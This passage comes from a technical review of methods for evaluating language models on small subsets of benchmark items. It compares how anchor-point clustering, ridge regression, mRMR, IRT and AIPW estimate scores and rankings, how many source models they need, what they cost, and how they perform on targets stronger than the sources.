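| Optimised together with the weights | Linear regression | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
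| Random | AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| IRT-based | gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| IRT-based | p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Clustering | Anchor point predictor | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Lasso | Lasso | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Random | Low-rank completion of the matrix | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Random | Plain mean | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Clustering | Weighted mean | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

(Lasso is a regression with a different penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero and so chooses the items and their weights in one step.)

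With 50 items, replacing the plain mean of a random sample with ridge regression reduced the score error on all 19 benchmarks, by 37% on average. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%. Ridge regression on a single random set also beat the methods that chose items by clustering or optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on learning to predict the full score, and that the choice of items has a minor effect.

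Ridge is also quick to fit. On ImageNet with 83 source models, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the search and 29 minutes for gp-IRT.

The gains shrank as the sets grew. Ridge on random items cut the error by 33% with 100 items and 28% with 200, while the search cut it by 36% and 30%. p-IRT was the most accurate method with 200 items, cutting the error by 36%. The anchor point predictor got worse with more items, particularly on small benchmarks, although it could still do well on large ones such as ImageNet.

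Zhang and colleagues also state that a random sample with twice as many items beat every other method, but their own averages don't support this. The plain mean of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, and three methods did better with 50 items, including ridge on a random set (2.9). The difference is smaller when the plain mean uses 200 items and the other methods use 100. The plain mean's error was then 2.1 points, which three methods matched and the search slightly beat.

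Doubling the sample is still a serious alternative to the regression, because it gives much of the same benefit without source models. Suppose a team has to pay for 62 source models to answer a benchmark of 1,000 items, at the same price per answer as the targets. The same money would buy answers to 50 extra items from each of 1,240 target models. The regression makes more sense when the source results are free.

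### When the choice of items does matter

Bowyer and colleagues (May 2026) reached a different conclusion about selection using much of the same data. For right-or-wrong scores, they used the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM-Lite results that Zhang and colleagues prepared. They chose 15, 30 or 50 source models, spread across the range of scores, and ranked all the others. They tested anchor sets containing 5%, 10% or 15% of each benchmark and repeated every experiment with five different splits of the models.

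With 30 or 50 source models, the combination of kernel ridge and mRMR item selection had the lowest score errors and the highest rank correlations. mRMR selects items that are informative about the full score but not redundant with each other. The figures below are for the seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. The average score errors give more weight to benchmarks on which the models' scores are close together.

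| Choice of items | Formula | Score error (points) | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 1.54 | 0.835 | 91.8% |
| mRMR | Ridge | 1.79 | 0.823 | 91.1% |
| Clustering in IRT space | gp-IRT | 1.85 | 0.796 | 89.8% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Kernel ridge | 1.86 | 0.800 | 90.0% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 1.93 | 0.776 | 88.8% |
| Random | AIPW | 2.38 | 0.770 | 88.5% |
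| Random | Plain mean | 2.80 | 0.770 | 88.5% |
| Clustering | Weighted mean | 3.77 | 0.744 | 87.2% |

With kernel ridge regression in both cases, replacing the best of 10,000 random sets with mRMR items reduced the score error from 1.86 to 1.54 points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 10.0% to 8.2%. So a good selection method can still improve on a long random search, even when the regression is strong.

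The choice of formula also affected the results. Kernel ridge improved on ordinary ridge for both sets of items, and it improved predictions from clustered anchors, whether the clusters came from raw answers or from IRT. Unlike a cluster weight, a regression weight can be small for an anchor that represents a large cluster badly. This suggests that the weighted mean partly explains the poor results of clustered anchors on right-or-wrong data.

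The advantage of kernel ridge over the older methods shrinks when there are far fewer source models than anchors, since the regression then has little data for each weight. *Putting HUMANS first* used ridge regression with only five source models at a time to predict how people would rate audio models. The regression did worse than the raw scores on random items at every set size, but better on well-chosen sets of 30 or more items.

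### Selection and prediction compared

Both studies find that regression gives much better score estimates than a plain mean, but neither shows that it gives much better rankings. In Bowyer and colleagues' results, ridge on the best of 10,000 random sets had a score error 31% below that of a plain random sample, but tau rose only from 0.770 to 0.776, within the margin of error. AIPW reduced the score error by 15% and left tau unchanged.

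Shared error is a likely reason. If a sample makes every model score 4 points too low, a regression on the source models can make the scores more accurate without changing their order. The 37% reduction that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore good evidence for using regression to estimate scores, but weak evidence about ranking.

Bowyer and colleagues test this more directly in another experiment, where they keep the items fixed and change only the formula. They also include the Plackett–Luce model, which is designed for rankings and treats each item as a vote for the models that solved it over those that didn't. The figures are Kendall's tau, again with 30 source models and 10% of the items, and are slightly lower than in the previous table.

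| Choice of items | Plain mean | Ridge | Kernel ridge | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.735 |

On mRMR items, counting right answers ranked the models as well as kernel ridge did, and better than ordinary ridge. On the random sets, kernel ridge was slightly better than counting, but ordinary ridge was not. Switching from random to mRMR items made a larger difference than any change of formula, except that Plackett–Luce did poorly on the random sets.

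For estimating scores, Zhang and colleagues are right that a regression on random items gives most of the available gain, though better items can reduce the error further. For ranking, the choice of items seems to matter more than the formula. Zhang and colleagues looked only at score errors when they concluded that selection plays a minor part, and they didn't test mRMR. A team that only needs a ranking could count the right answers on mRMR items, but it would still need a regression to report scores, because mRMR tends to select items of medium difficulty.

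This evidence is narrow despite the number of benchmarks. The detailed comparison of rankings comes from a single leaderboard, and both studies used its results. The 10% sets also ranged from 54 items for IFEval, a test of following instructions, to about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro, whereas Vivek and colleagues tested their rankings on sets of 1 to 30 items. Yauney and colleagues likewise found that weighted anchors ranked models better than random items when the sets were extremely small. The target models also came from the same performance range as the source models. When Zhang and colleagues used weaker models to predict stronger ones, ridge regression lost its advantage over the plain mean.

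## How many source models are needed and which ones

Every method that learns from source models must estimate which items behave alike, and each source model provides only one number per item. With ten source models, the correlation between two items is computed from ten pairs of numbers, and the anchor point predictor also fits each of its lines to ten pairs. A small pool makes these estimates unreliable, and a badly chosen pool can make them misleading for the models a team wants to rank.

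### Correlations that arise by chance

If two items have a true correlation of 0.8 and the models' logits are normally distributed, a sample of ten source models will show a correlation between about 0.34 and 0.95 in 95% of cases. With 50 source models, the range narrows to 0.67–0.88. This sampling error can put an item in the wrong cluster even when the anchor set contains a good match for it.

Unrelated items can also look related. The table shows how often two items with a true correlation of zero would have an observed correlation above 0.8, and the expected number of such pairs in a benchmark of 6,000 unrelated items.

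| Independent source models | Share of unrelated pairs above 0.8 | Number among 18 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 940,000 |
| 10 | 0.27% | 49,000 |
| 15 | 0.017% | 3,100 |
| 20 | 0.001% | 200 |

Ten source models would produce nearly 50,000 strong correlations by chance alone. Real pools may produce more, because the calculation assumes that the source models are independent. Two versions of one model, or one model with two prompts, tend to make the same mistakes, so ten rows of the matrix can provide less evidence than ten independent models would.

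Vivek and colleagues checked for this problem and concluded that spuriously high correlations were not common. They drew 200 items each from MNLI and SST-2, fitted a trend line to every pair of items, and plotted the slopes and intercepts, once with 10 source models and once with all 87. Even with 10, the highly correlated pairs tended to have slopes near 1 and intercepts near 0, meaning that models were about equally confident on both items.

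Most of the strong correlations on these tasks are probably real. Two hundred items make 19,900 pairs, and chance would lift only about 54 of them above a correlation of 0.8. On SST-2, nearly all items really are correlated. The slopes are weak evidence, because if two unrelated items happen to correlate at 0.9 and confidence varies equally on both, their trend line will have a slope of 0.9 anyway. The intercepts are more convincing, because chance would not favour pairs of equal difficulty.

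That reassurance doesn't apply to benchmarks whose items have little in common. If an item is unrelated to all 30 anchors, and the anchors are unrelated to each other, the item's best correlation with an anchor would typically be about 0.64 with ten source models and 0.28 with 50. With ten models, the item would seem to fit its cluster reasonably well. Vivek and colleagues concede that this may have happened on MMLU's Global Facts questions, where they had seven source models and the learned correlations were "likely to be weak or spurious". With seven models, the chance rate is 1.5%, more than five times the rate with ten.

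Right-or-wrong scores make a small pool even less informative. Five source models can produce only 32 different patterns of answers to an item, and ten can produce 1,024. If 80% of models solve each of two unrelated items, the items' columns will be identical 15% of the time with five source models and 2% of the time with ten, and no clustering algorithm can separate items with identical columns.

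### How many are enough

Vivek and colleagues repeated their test of predicted answers on GLUE with different numbers of source models, always using 10 anchors. The table shows agreement, the average share of a target's answers that each method matched.

| Source models | Anchor point predictor | Copying the most similar source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
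| 50 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Most of the predictor's gain comes from the first five extra models. Copying keeps improving for longer, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a model very similar to the target. Adding source models didn't help with the unusual targets. On MNLI, the standard deviation of agreement across targets was 0.20 at every pool size. These results are for predicted answers, and there is no matching table for rankings.

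Yauney and colleagues tested rankings with pools of 10 to 300 source models on four benchmarks. They measured the MDAD, the smallest performance gap at which a set of items orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time. For nearly every benchmark and set size, adding source models lowered the MDAD only modestly. The clearest gain was for anchor points on BIG-Bench Hard and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the pool grew from 10 to 50 models. Larger pools brought no further gain there. For every method, running the target models on slightly more items helped more than adding source models.

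These two experiments clustered items on models' confidences. The number of source models matters more when researchers have only right-or-wrong scores. *Learning More from Less* compared pools of 5 to 20 source models on five benchmarks, using 30 items each time. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same two rankings. RepCore, the paper's own method, uses more than right-or-wrong scores.

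| Source models | Anchor Points, right-or-wrong scores | Combined IRT | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.640 | 0.822 | 0.860 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| 15 | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.828 | 0.864 |

Thirty random items had an average correlation of 0.849, and this version of Anchor Points needed 15 source models to match that. It did much worse with five because five models can produce only 32 patterns of right and wrong answers. With 30 clusters, nearly every pattern gets its own anchor, so a single item has to represent all the items that all five models solved. The estimated scores were off by 21 points on average.

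The number of source models needed also depends on the size of the anchor set. With ten source models and 10 items, Anchor Points had an average correlation of 0.714, compared with 0.672 for random sampling and 0.712 for RepCore. With 50 items, its correlation was 0.830, well below the 0.901 for random sampling. Ten source models seem to be enough to sort items into a few broad groups, but not into 50 narrow ones.

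In one test, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 3 to 15 source models with *HoloCosm*, a method for benchmarks that score each answer on several metrics. They kept a fifth of the 235 items in a benchmark of scientific idea generation and ranked the same ten target models each time. Six source models gave the highest Spearman correlation, 0.954, compared with 0.948 for fifteen.

That gap is too small to show that the pool of six is better. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of ten changes the correlation by 0.012, which is twice the gap. But the test suggests that the extra nine models added little. HoloCosm also needs less information from its source models than clustering does, because it searches for a subset whose averages reproduce the models' known scores and doesn't have to estimate which pairs of items belong together.

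Clustering did badly with the same number of source models. Lin and colleagues used six source models to choose a fifth of the items on three benchmarks with a single metric. Their version of Anchor Points ranked the targets with an average correlation of 0.651, compared with 0.993 for random items and 0.988 for HoloCosm. This may be partly because correlation is undefined for an item that all the source models solve. If 80% of models can solve an item, six independent source models will all solve it 26% of the time. The sets were also large, and anchor points tend to do worst with large sets.

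For clustering on confidences, the minimum of ten source models that Vivek and colleagues recommend looks reasonable, and there is little reason to use more than 50. For clustering on right-or-wrong scores, 15 to 20 is safer. Methods that fit many parameters, such as the neural network in *SparseEval*, need far more.

### Which families to include

Vivek and colleagues also tested whether patterns learned from one family of models hold for another. For each GLUE task, they fitted trend lines to 1,000 strongly correlated pairs of items within one family, then used the lines to estimate the confidences of models from another family. Most errors were low, and they were lowest when the source models came from all the families.

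Patterns from the fine-tuned BERT-type models transferred poorly, possibly because these models differed from each other in a simple way. On every task, one or two numbers per model were enough to approximate their confidences, whereas the OpenAI models needed three to seven. If models in a family differ mainly in how well they learned the task, their confidences on nearly all items will rise and fall together. The correlations between items will be high but will contain little information about the finer differences between models that learn the task from a prompt.

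A mixed pool doesn't have to include models from the targets' developer. When Vivek and colleagues ranked OpenAI models using ten free, open models as sources, the weighted score beat random sampling on all six tasks. The gain in the area under the tau curve was largest on QQP (0.729 against 0.606) and smallest on RTE (0.372 against 0.335). The weighted score averaged 0.573 across the tasks, almost the same as the 0.570 it averaged with five OpenAI models as sources. The pools differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a team can avoid paying for commercial source models.

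*Learning More from Less* also reports better results from mixed pools in more recent tests of RepCore with 30 items, averaged over the same five benchmarks. One benchmark includes images, so the tests on it use the Ovis and InternVL families instead of the text-only Qwen and Llama models.

| Source models | Spearman correlation | Score error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed families and abilities | 0.868 | 4.9 |
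| Qwen or Ovis only | 0.848 | 5.7 |
| Llama or InternVL only | 0.686 | 5.8 |
| Strong models only | 0.778 | 9.2 |
| Weak models only | 0.799 | 5.5 |

The two single-family pools had nearly the same score error but very different rankings, so checking only the score error would have hidden how badly the Llama and InternVL pool ranked the targets. Mixing families is an easy precaution, since it's hard to know in advance which family will work.

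### Spreading source models over the score range

The poor results for the strong-only and weak-only pools have a statistical explanation. Suppose a model's logit on each item is its ability minus the item's difficulty, plus some noise that is specific to that model and item. The correlation between any two items is then:

correlation = (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

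If the source models' abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. With ten source models, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be very hard to detect.

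Lin and colleagues compared six source models drawn at random with six taken at equal intervals down the candidates' score ranking, using a benchmark for extracting structured data from audio. They used each pool to choose about 23 of the 115 items for ranking nine target models. Averaged over five metrics, the Spearman correlation was 0.852 with the evenly spaced pool and 0.690 with the random pool. The evenly spaced pool also had 23% lower score error, and it did better on both measures for every metric.

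This result comes from one small benchmark with three random seeds, so the gain could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the direction makes sense, since six models drawn at random can miss an entire part of the score range. With 24 candidates, a random six will include none of the strongest six about 14% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also spread their source models over the range of scores, whereas Vivek and colleagues drew theirs at random. Spreading them requires at least a rough idea of each candidate's score, which a public leaderboard or a small random sample of items can provide.

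If the source models vary widely in ability, the correlations will mostly reflect general strength, so they may be less useful for separating targets of similar ability that differ in particular skills. A wide spread also doesn't help if every target is stronger than the best available source model.

### When there are few results to learn from

A new benchmark may have complete results from only a few models. One response is to get more information from each source run.

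RepCore is a five-step method that uses hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. Two models may both get an item right but have different hidden states, so these numbers can contain information that the score leaves out.

1. Run each source model on every item and save the final layer's hidden state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer.
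2. Convert the hidden states to a common format. Each source model gets its own conversion layer, followed by a small neural network that all the source models share and that reduces each state to 32 numbers. Training adjusts both so that the 32 numbers predict whether the answer was right.
3. Average each item's 32 numbers over the source models.
4. Cluster the items by the direction of these averages and keep the item closest to each cluster's centre.
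5. Run the target models on the chosen items and estimate their full scores with a regression fitted separately to each target.

Target models only have to provide answers, so they can be closed commercial models. The source models have to be open enough for the team to read their hidden states.

With ten source models and 30 items, RepCore's average Spearman correlation was 0.868, compared with 0.849 for random sampling. *Learning More from Less* also tested a version that replaced the hidden states with right-or-wrong scores in the clustering step and kept the same regression. The correlation fell to 0.850, so clustering on ten models' scores barely improved on random sampling, and the hidden states provided nearly all of the gain. That gain was still small, and it shrank to 0.013 with 50 items.

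RepCore can also work when some source models are closed, by substituting hidden states from open models that gave similar answers. When half of the hidden states were missing at random, the average correlation over all set sizes fell only from 0.842 to 0.833. When the missing half came from the models that behaved least like the others, it fell to 0.805, below the 0.818 for random sampling. It is therefore better, if possible, for the unusual models in a pool to be open.

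Another option is to combine a few models' results with facts about the items. *SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with results from 5 to 20 models, which it calls "anchor LLMs". It then measures the items' difficulty, their quality and how widely they are spread across the dataset. A trained model uses these results and measurements to predict how well each candidate subset would reproduce the full ranking, and the subset predicted to do this best becomes the anchor set.

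The chosen sets contained 1% to 20% of the items and preserved rankings on ten benchmarks significantly better than other methods of shortening a benchmark. Saranathan and colleagues report that this cuts evaluation costs by 80% to 99%. Those percentages match the share of items each new model skips, so they appear to exclude the cost of the source runs.

A third approach uses existing, incomplete results. Every Eval Ever, a public store of item-level results, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks, but only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations have results, and 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. A response matrix built from this store would be mostly empty, so we couldn't compute most of the correlations needed for clustering.

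*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares models on similar questions instead of identical ones. It uses text embeddings to measure how similar two questions or two responses are. For two models, the method compares each response from one with each response from the other and averages the similarities, giving more weight to pairs whose questions are more alike.

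Suppose model A answered questions 1 and 2, and model B answered only question 3. Question 3 has a similarity of 0.9 to question 1 and 0.1 to question 2. B's response has a similarity of 0.8 to A's first response and 0.2 to its second. The similarity between the models is then (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.74. The method uses these similarities to place all the models on an eight-dimensional map. It predicts the target's score on a task by averaging the scores of the five nearest models with results for that task.

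The first test used 93 models and 18 tasks, and each model answered its own randomly chosen items. With one item per task, the predicted scores were off by 13.7 points on average, compared with 29.2 points when the single answer was scored as right or wrong. On 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, the errors were 7.0 and 22.4 points. When predicting a model's scores, Helm and colleagues excluded every model from the same developer so that the method couldn't just rely on closely related models.

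The advantage was gone by eight items per task in the first test, where the plain average did better than the map (9.2 points against 10.9), although a mixture of the two did best (7.3). The method also needs the text of the responses, which many leaderboards don't publish.

Helm and colleagues report only score errors. The benefit for rankings may be smaller, because target models that answer different items don't share the same sampling error. Results from unmatched items are useful for learning about earlier models, but a team should give all its new models the same anchor set.

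### When the source runs pay for themselves

Suppose a benchmark has N items, the anchor set has n, and a team pays the same price per answer for its S source models as for its targets. Compared with running every target in full, the source runs have paid for themselves once the number of target models reaches:

S × N / (N − n)

But hardly anyone choosing between shortcuts would otherwise run every target in full. The alternative is a random sample, perhaps with more items to make up for its lower accuracy. If m random items rank models as well as n anchors, each target saves only m − n answers, and the break-even point becomes:

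S × N / (m − n)

On MMLU-Pro, Yauney and colleagues found an MDAD of 4.1 points with 50 anchor points and 4.4 points with 100 random items. The two sets were about equally reliable, so we roughly count one anchor point as two random items. Yauney and colleagues used 300 source models, and in the table we generously assume that smaller pools would do as well. The benchmark has 1,000 items.

| Source results | Cost, in target-model answers | Targets needed, against full runs | Targets needed, against 100 random items |
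|---|---|---|---|
| Public item-level results | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 open models, at a twentieth of the price | 500 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 models at full price | 6,000 | 7 | 120 |
| 10 models at full price | 10,000 | 11 | 200 |
| 50 models at full price | 50,000 | 53 | 1,000 |
| 300 models at full price | 300,000 | 316 | 6,000 |

If the source models' results are public, the method saves answers starting with the first target model. Those results have to cover the same items as the team's own runs, and preferably use the same prompts and scoring rules. Public right-or-wrong results are much easier to find than confidences, so the exchange rate may be worse than the one in the table. With ten source models and 30 items, the right-or-wrong version of Anchor Points ranked models less well than 30 random items did, and in that case running the source models would never save answers overall.

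When no public results are available, the price of the source models matters most. Ten small open models can recover their cost within a single project, while ten expensive ones need 200 target models to break even. Cost grows in proportion to the number of source models, but accuracy levels off, so using 50 instead of 10 is hard to justify unless the team expects to rank thousands of models.

Sometimes the source runs add no extra work because the team needs full results for some of its own models anyway. If it has 40 checkpoints to compare, running 10 in full and the other 30 on 50 anchors takes 11,500 answers, compared with 40,000 for running all 40 in full. Giving all 40 the same 100 random items would take only 4,000, so the random sample requires less evaluation unless the team has another use for the ten full runs.

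## Ranking models that are stronger than or unlike the source models

In most of the comparisons so far, the source and target models came from the same range of ability, a setting called interpolation. Extrapolation means ranking targets outside that range, usually above it. Zhang and colleagues consider extrapolation more common in practice, because people run benchmarks largely to find out whether a new model is better than existing ones.

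### What goes wrong above the sources' range

Anchor selection can't distinguish between items that every source model failed. Suppose all the source models failed 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. With right-or-wrong scores, these items have identical columns, so K-means puts them in one cluster, and a single anchor represents them with a weight of 0.3. Target V can solve 200 of them and target W 100. These items should add 20 points to V's score and 10 to W's, but the anchor adds 30 points if a model answers it correctly and none otherwise. If V's and W's successes are unrelated, V scores higher on the anchor 44% of the time, they tie 44% of the time, and W scores higher 11% of the time.

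Ridge regression gives a weight of zero to any item that all the sources failed, because such an item can't help explain why their scores differ. A target then gets no credit for solving these items, although they may be the ones that best separate the strongest models. Predictions also tend to stay close to the scores of the source models. In the earlier example with four sources, ridge regression predicted 75 for any model that solved both anchors, whether its true score was 80 or 95.

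The third problem is a ceiling effect. mRMR tends to choose items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may solve all of them. Suppose two target models have true scores of 80% and 86%, but solve each anchor with probabilities of 97% and 99%. If their mistakes are independent, both will get a perfect score on 20 anchors, and tie, about 44% of the time. On 20 random items, the weaker model would fail about four.

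Comparing models by their confidences makes exact ties unlikely, because two models that both solve an item can still assign different confidences to it. But items on which weak models' confidences rise and fall together may not show the same pattern for strong models.

### How much the score errors grow

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of 11 methods with a harder split. On each of the 19 benchmarks, they used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets, leaving out the 20% in between. The table gives average score errors in percentage points.

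| Choice of items | Formula | Same range, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random | Plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| IRT-based | gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| IRT-based | p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Clustering | Weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Optimised together with the weights | Linear regression | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
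| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clustering | Anchor point predictor | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Random | Ridge | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random | Low-rank completion of the matrix | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The plain mean doesn't use the source models, so its error hardly changed. Ridge regression on random items went from one of the best methods to one of the worst. Going from 50 to 200 items more than halved the error of the plain mean, but reduced the error of ridge regression only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of ridge regression's error must be systematic, because random noise would have shrunk much more.

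The weighted anchor score got only slightly worse, while the error of the anchor point predictor nearly quadrupled. This is consistent with what Vivek and colleagues suspected, that the predictor relies too heavily on target models behaving like the source models.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also tested targets with accuracy below and above 80%, using only sources below 80%. Ridge regression still beat the plain mean for targets similar to the sources, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80%.

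### Measuring how alike two models are

A target can also be unlike the sources without being stronger. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues take the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and correct it for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a target solves 80% of the items and a source solves 60%. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.32. The target's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the sources.

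A large difference in strength limits the similarity score between two models. A target that solves 90% of the items and a source that solves 40% can agree on at most half of them, even if the target solves everything the source solves, so their score can't exceed 0.14. A low score can therefore reflect an unusual pattern of mistakes, a large gap in ability, or both.

Zhang and colleagues then compared similarity with score error. The score of a model that solves nearly every item is easier to estimate from a sample, so they first divided each error by the standard deviation of the model's item scores (0.5 for a model at 50%, 0.3 for one at 90%). For almost every method except random sampling, errors were larger for less similar targets. With ridge regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation near −0.2 is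 weak, though, so similarity may be a poor guide to the error for any single model.

### What happens to the ranking

These results all concern scores, and errors that all the target models share don't change their ranking. Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test that also measured rankings.

The experiment used the seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. The targets were again the top 30% of models. The sources came from the weakest half or, in an easier version, from the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap between sources and targets. The first three columns of figures are Kendall's tau.

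| Choice of items | Formula | Same range | Sources from weakest 70% | Sources from weakest half | Score error, weakest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | AIPW | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.767 | 2.9 |
| Random | Plain mean | 0.770 | 0.751 | 0.758 | 3.1 |
| Clustering in IRT space | gp-IRT | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| Clustering | Weighted mean | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 9.0 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Kernel ridge | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.595 | 10.4 |
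| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 0.835 | 0.586 | 0.511 | 10.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 0.776 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 10.5 |
| mRMR | Ridge | 0.823 | 0.512 | 0.393 | 11.3 |

Rankings also get worse when the source models are weaker than the targets. Ignoring ties, mRMR with kernel ridge ordered 92% of model pairs correctly when sources and targets came from the same range, but only 76% when the sources came from the weakest half. The mean score on a random sample of items, which uses no source models, stayed at about 88%. Its small drop suggests that the top models were only slightly harder to order than the full range, so nearly all of the other methods' drop in accuracy must come from what they learned on weaker models.

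The regressions seem to have caused much of the loss in ranking accuracy. The search chooses among randomly drawn sets, so its items should be fairly similar to an ordinary random sample. Yet ridge regression on those items had a tau of 0.46, compared with 0.76 for a plain average of random items. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test a plain count of right answers on mRMR items in this setting, so it's unclear how much the choice of medium-difficulty items contributed to the loss.

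Weighted anchors ranked the targets much better than mRMR with kernel ridge did, although their score error was not much lower (9.0 points versus 10.5). This is probably because more of the anchors' error was shared between targets.

Including somewhat stronger sources helped mRMR with kernel ridge. Drawing sources from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half reduced its score error from 10.5 to 7.6 points and raised its tau from 0.511 to 0.586, but its tau was still far below that of random sampling.

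### New releases, new families and specialists

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their IRT-based method on the most recent quarter of 395 leaderboard models, which covered about three weeks of releases. With 100 items per benchmark, the average score error was still around 2 points. The results were similar when they used only the oldest quarter as source models and predicted the scores of models from the following three months. Their rank correlation plots also showed that small item sets could rank the newer models well. However, a newer model isn't necessarily stronger than all the older ones.

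These results conflict less than they appear to. A split by date probably leaves a lot of overlap in ability between source and target models, whereas Zhang and colleagues ensured there was none. Maia Polo and colleagues themselves warn that a rapid increase in ability could cause larger errors. In the other two studies, the IRT-based methods were also among those that handled stronger targets best.

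Unfamiliar model families seem to be less of a problem than models stronger than the sources. Bowyer and colleagues removed one family at a time from the sources and used it as the target group. They did this for Qwen, with nearly 60 models, and for the Google, IBM, Meta and 01.AI families, with about 20 each. On six benchmarks, the tau of mRMR with kernel ridge fell only from 0.814 to 0.798. Weighted anchors fell from 0.714 to 0.689, and random sampling from 0.745 to 0.741. The differences between methods were uncertain because each test covered a single family, but no method's tau fell as sharply as it did with stronger targets.

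Maia Polo and colleagues estimated MMLU scores for 40 models that developers had fine-tuned for areas such as code, biology and finance. Clustering on right-or-wrong scores was clearly less accurate on these specialised models, while clustering in IRT space was only slightly affected. One likely reason is that the IRT-based anchors had more even weights. A specialised model's unexpected answer to one anchor distorts the estimate more if that anchor counts for a tenth of the score than if it counts for a hundredth.

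### Correcting predictions with the target's own answers

When Zhang and colleagues tested targets stronger than the source models, only AIPW beat the plain mean on average. AIPW adjusts the mean of a random sample for how easy or hard the sampled items seem. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s for studies with missing data, which here are the target's answers to the items outside the sample. AIPW fits its regression to the target's own answers, whereas the ridge regression that failed was fitted only to data from the source models.

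Suppose a strong target model solves 45 of 50 sampled items on a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 72% on the sampled items and 70% on the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy. Since 95% of the items are untested, the estimate is 90 + 0.95 × (70 − 72), or about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two predicted averages, so it doesn't matter that both are far too low for this target. If the regression learned nothing and predicted the same value for every item, the difference would be zero and the estimate would be the plain sample mean of 90%.

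With 50 items, AIPW reduced the score error by an average of 12.6% for stronger targets and beat the plain mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The reduction was 30.4% when sources and targets came from the same range. The gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the target's actual answers across items. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the fraction of variance removed from the estimate is at most the square of that correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.5 removes up to a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical error by up to about 13%.

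The benefit of AIPW shrinks as the sample grows relative to the benchmark. With 200 items, it reduced the error for stronger targets by only 2.3%. AIPW also still relies partly on the targets being similar to the sources. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than a plain mean of 100 items, but less accurate for the targets least like the sources.

The AIPW correction shows little sign of improving rankings. In Bowyer and colleagues' test with the weakest source models, AIPW had a tau of 0.767 and the plain mean 0.758, each with a margin of error above 0.01. A team that only wants to rank its models could leave the correction out.

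### Choosing similar sources for each target

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) introduces TailoredBench, which uses a target's first few answers to find out which sources it resembles.

1. Cluster the items using all the sources' results and take 10 anchors as a probe set.
2. Run every target on the probe set.
3. For each target, keep the sources whose results on the probe set are closest to its own. The number of sources is the same for every target.
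4. Cluster the items again using only those sources. Keep the 10 probe items as anchors and add new ones, usually 10 to 30.
5. Run the target on the new anchors and estimate its results on all the other items.

The last step adjusts for differences in difficulty within a cluster. If c is the target's score on an anchor, the estimate for another item in the cluster is:

estimate = (c + 0.5) × (sources' average on the item + 0.5) / (sources' average on the anchor + 0.5) − 0.5

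Suppose 80% of the similar sources solved the anchor and 60% solved the other item. If the target solves the anchor, its estimated score on the other item is 1.5 × 1.1/1.3 − 0.5, or 0.77. If it fails the anchor, the estimate is −0.08. A score on a single item can't be negative, but the error does little harm when averaged over the whole benchmark.

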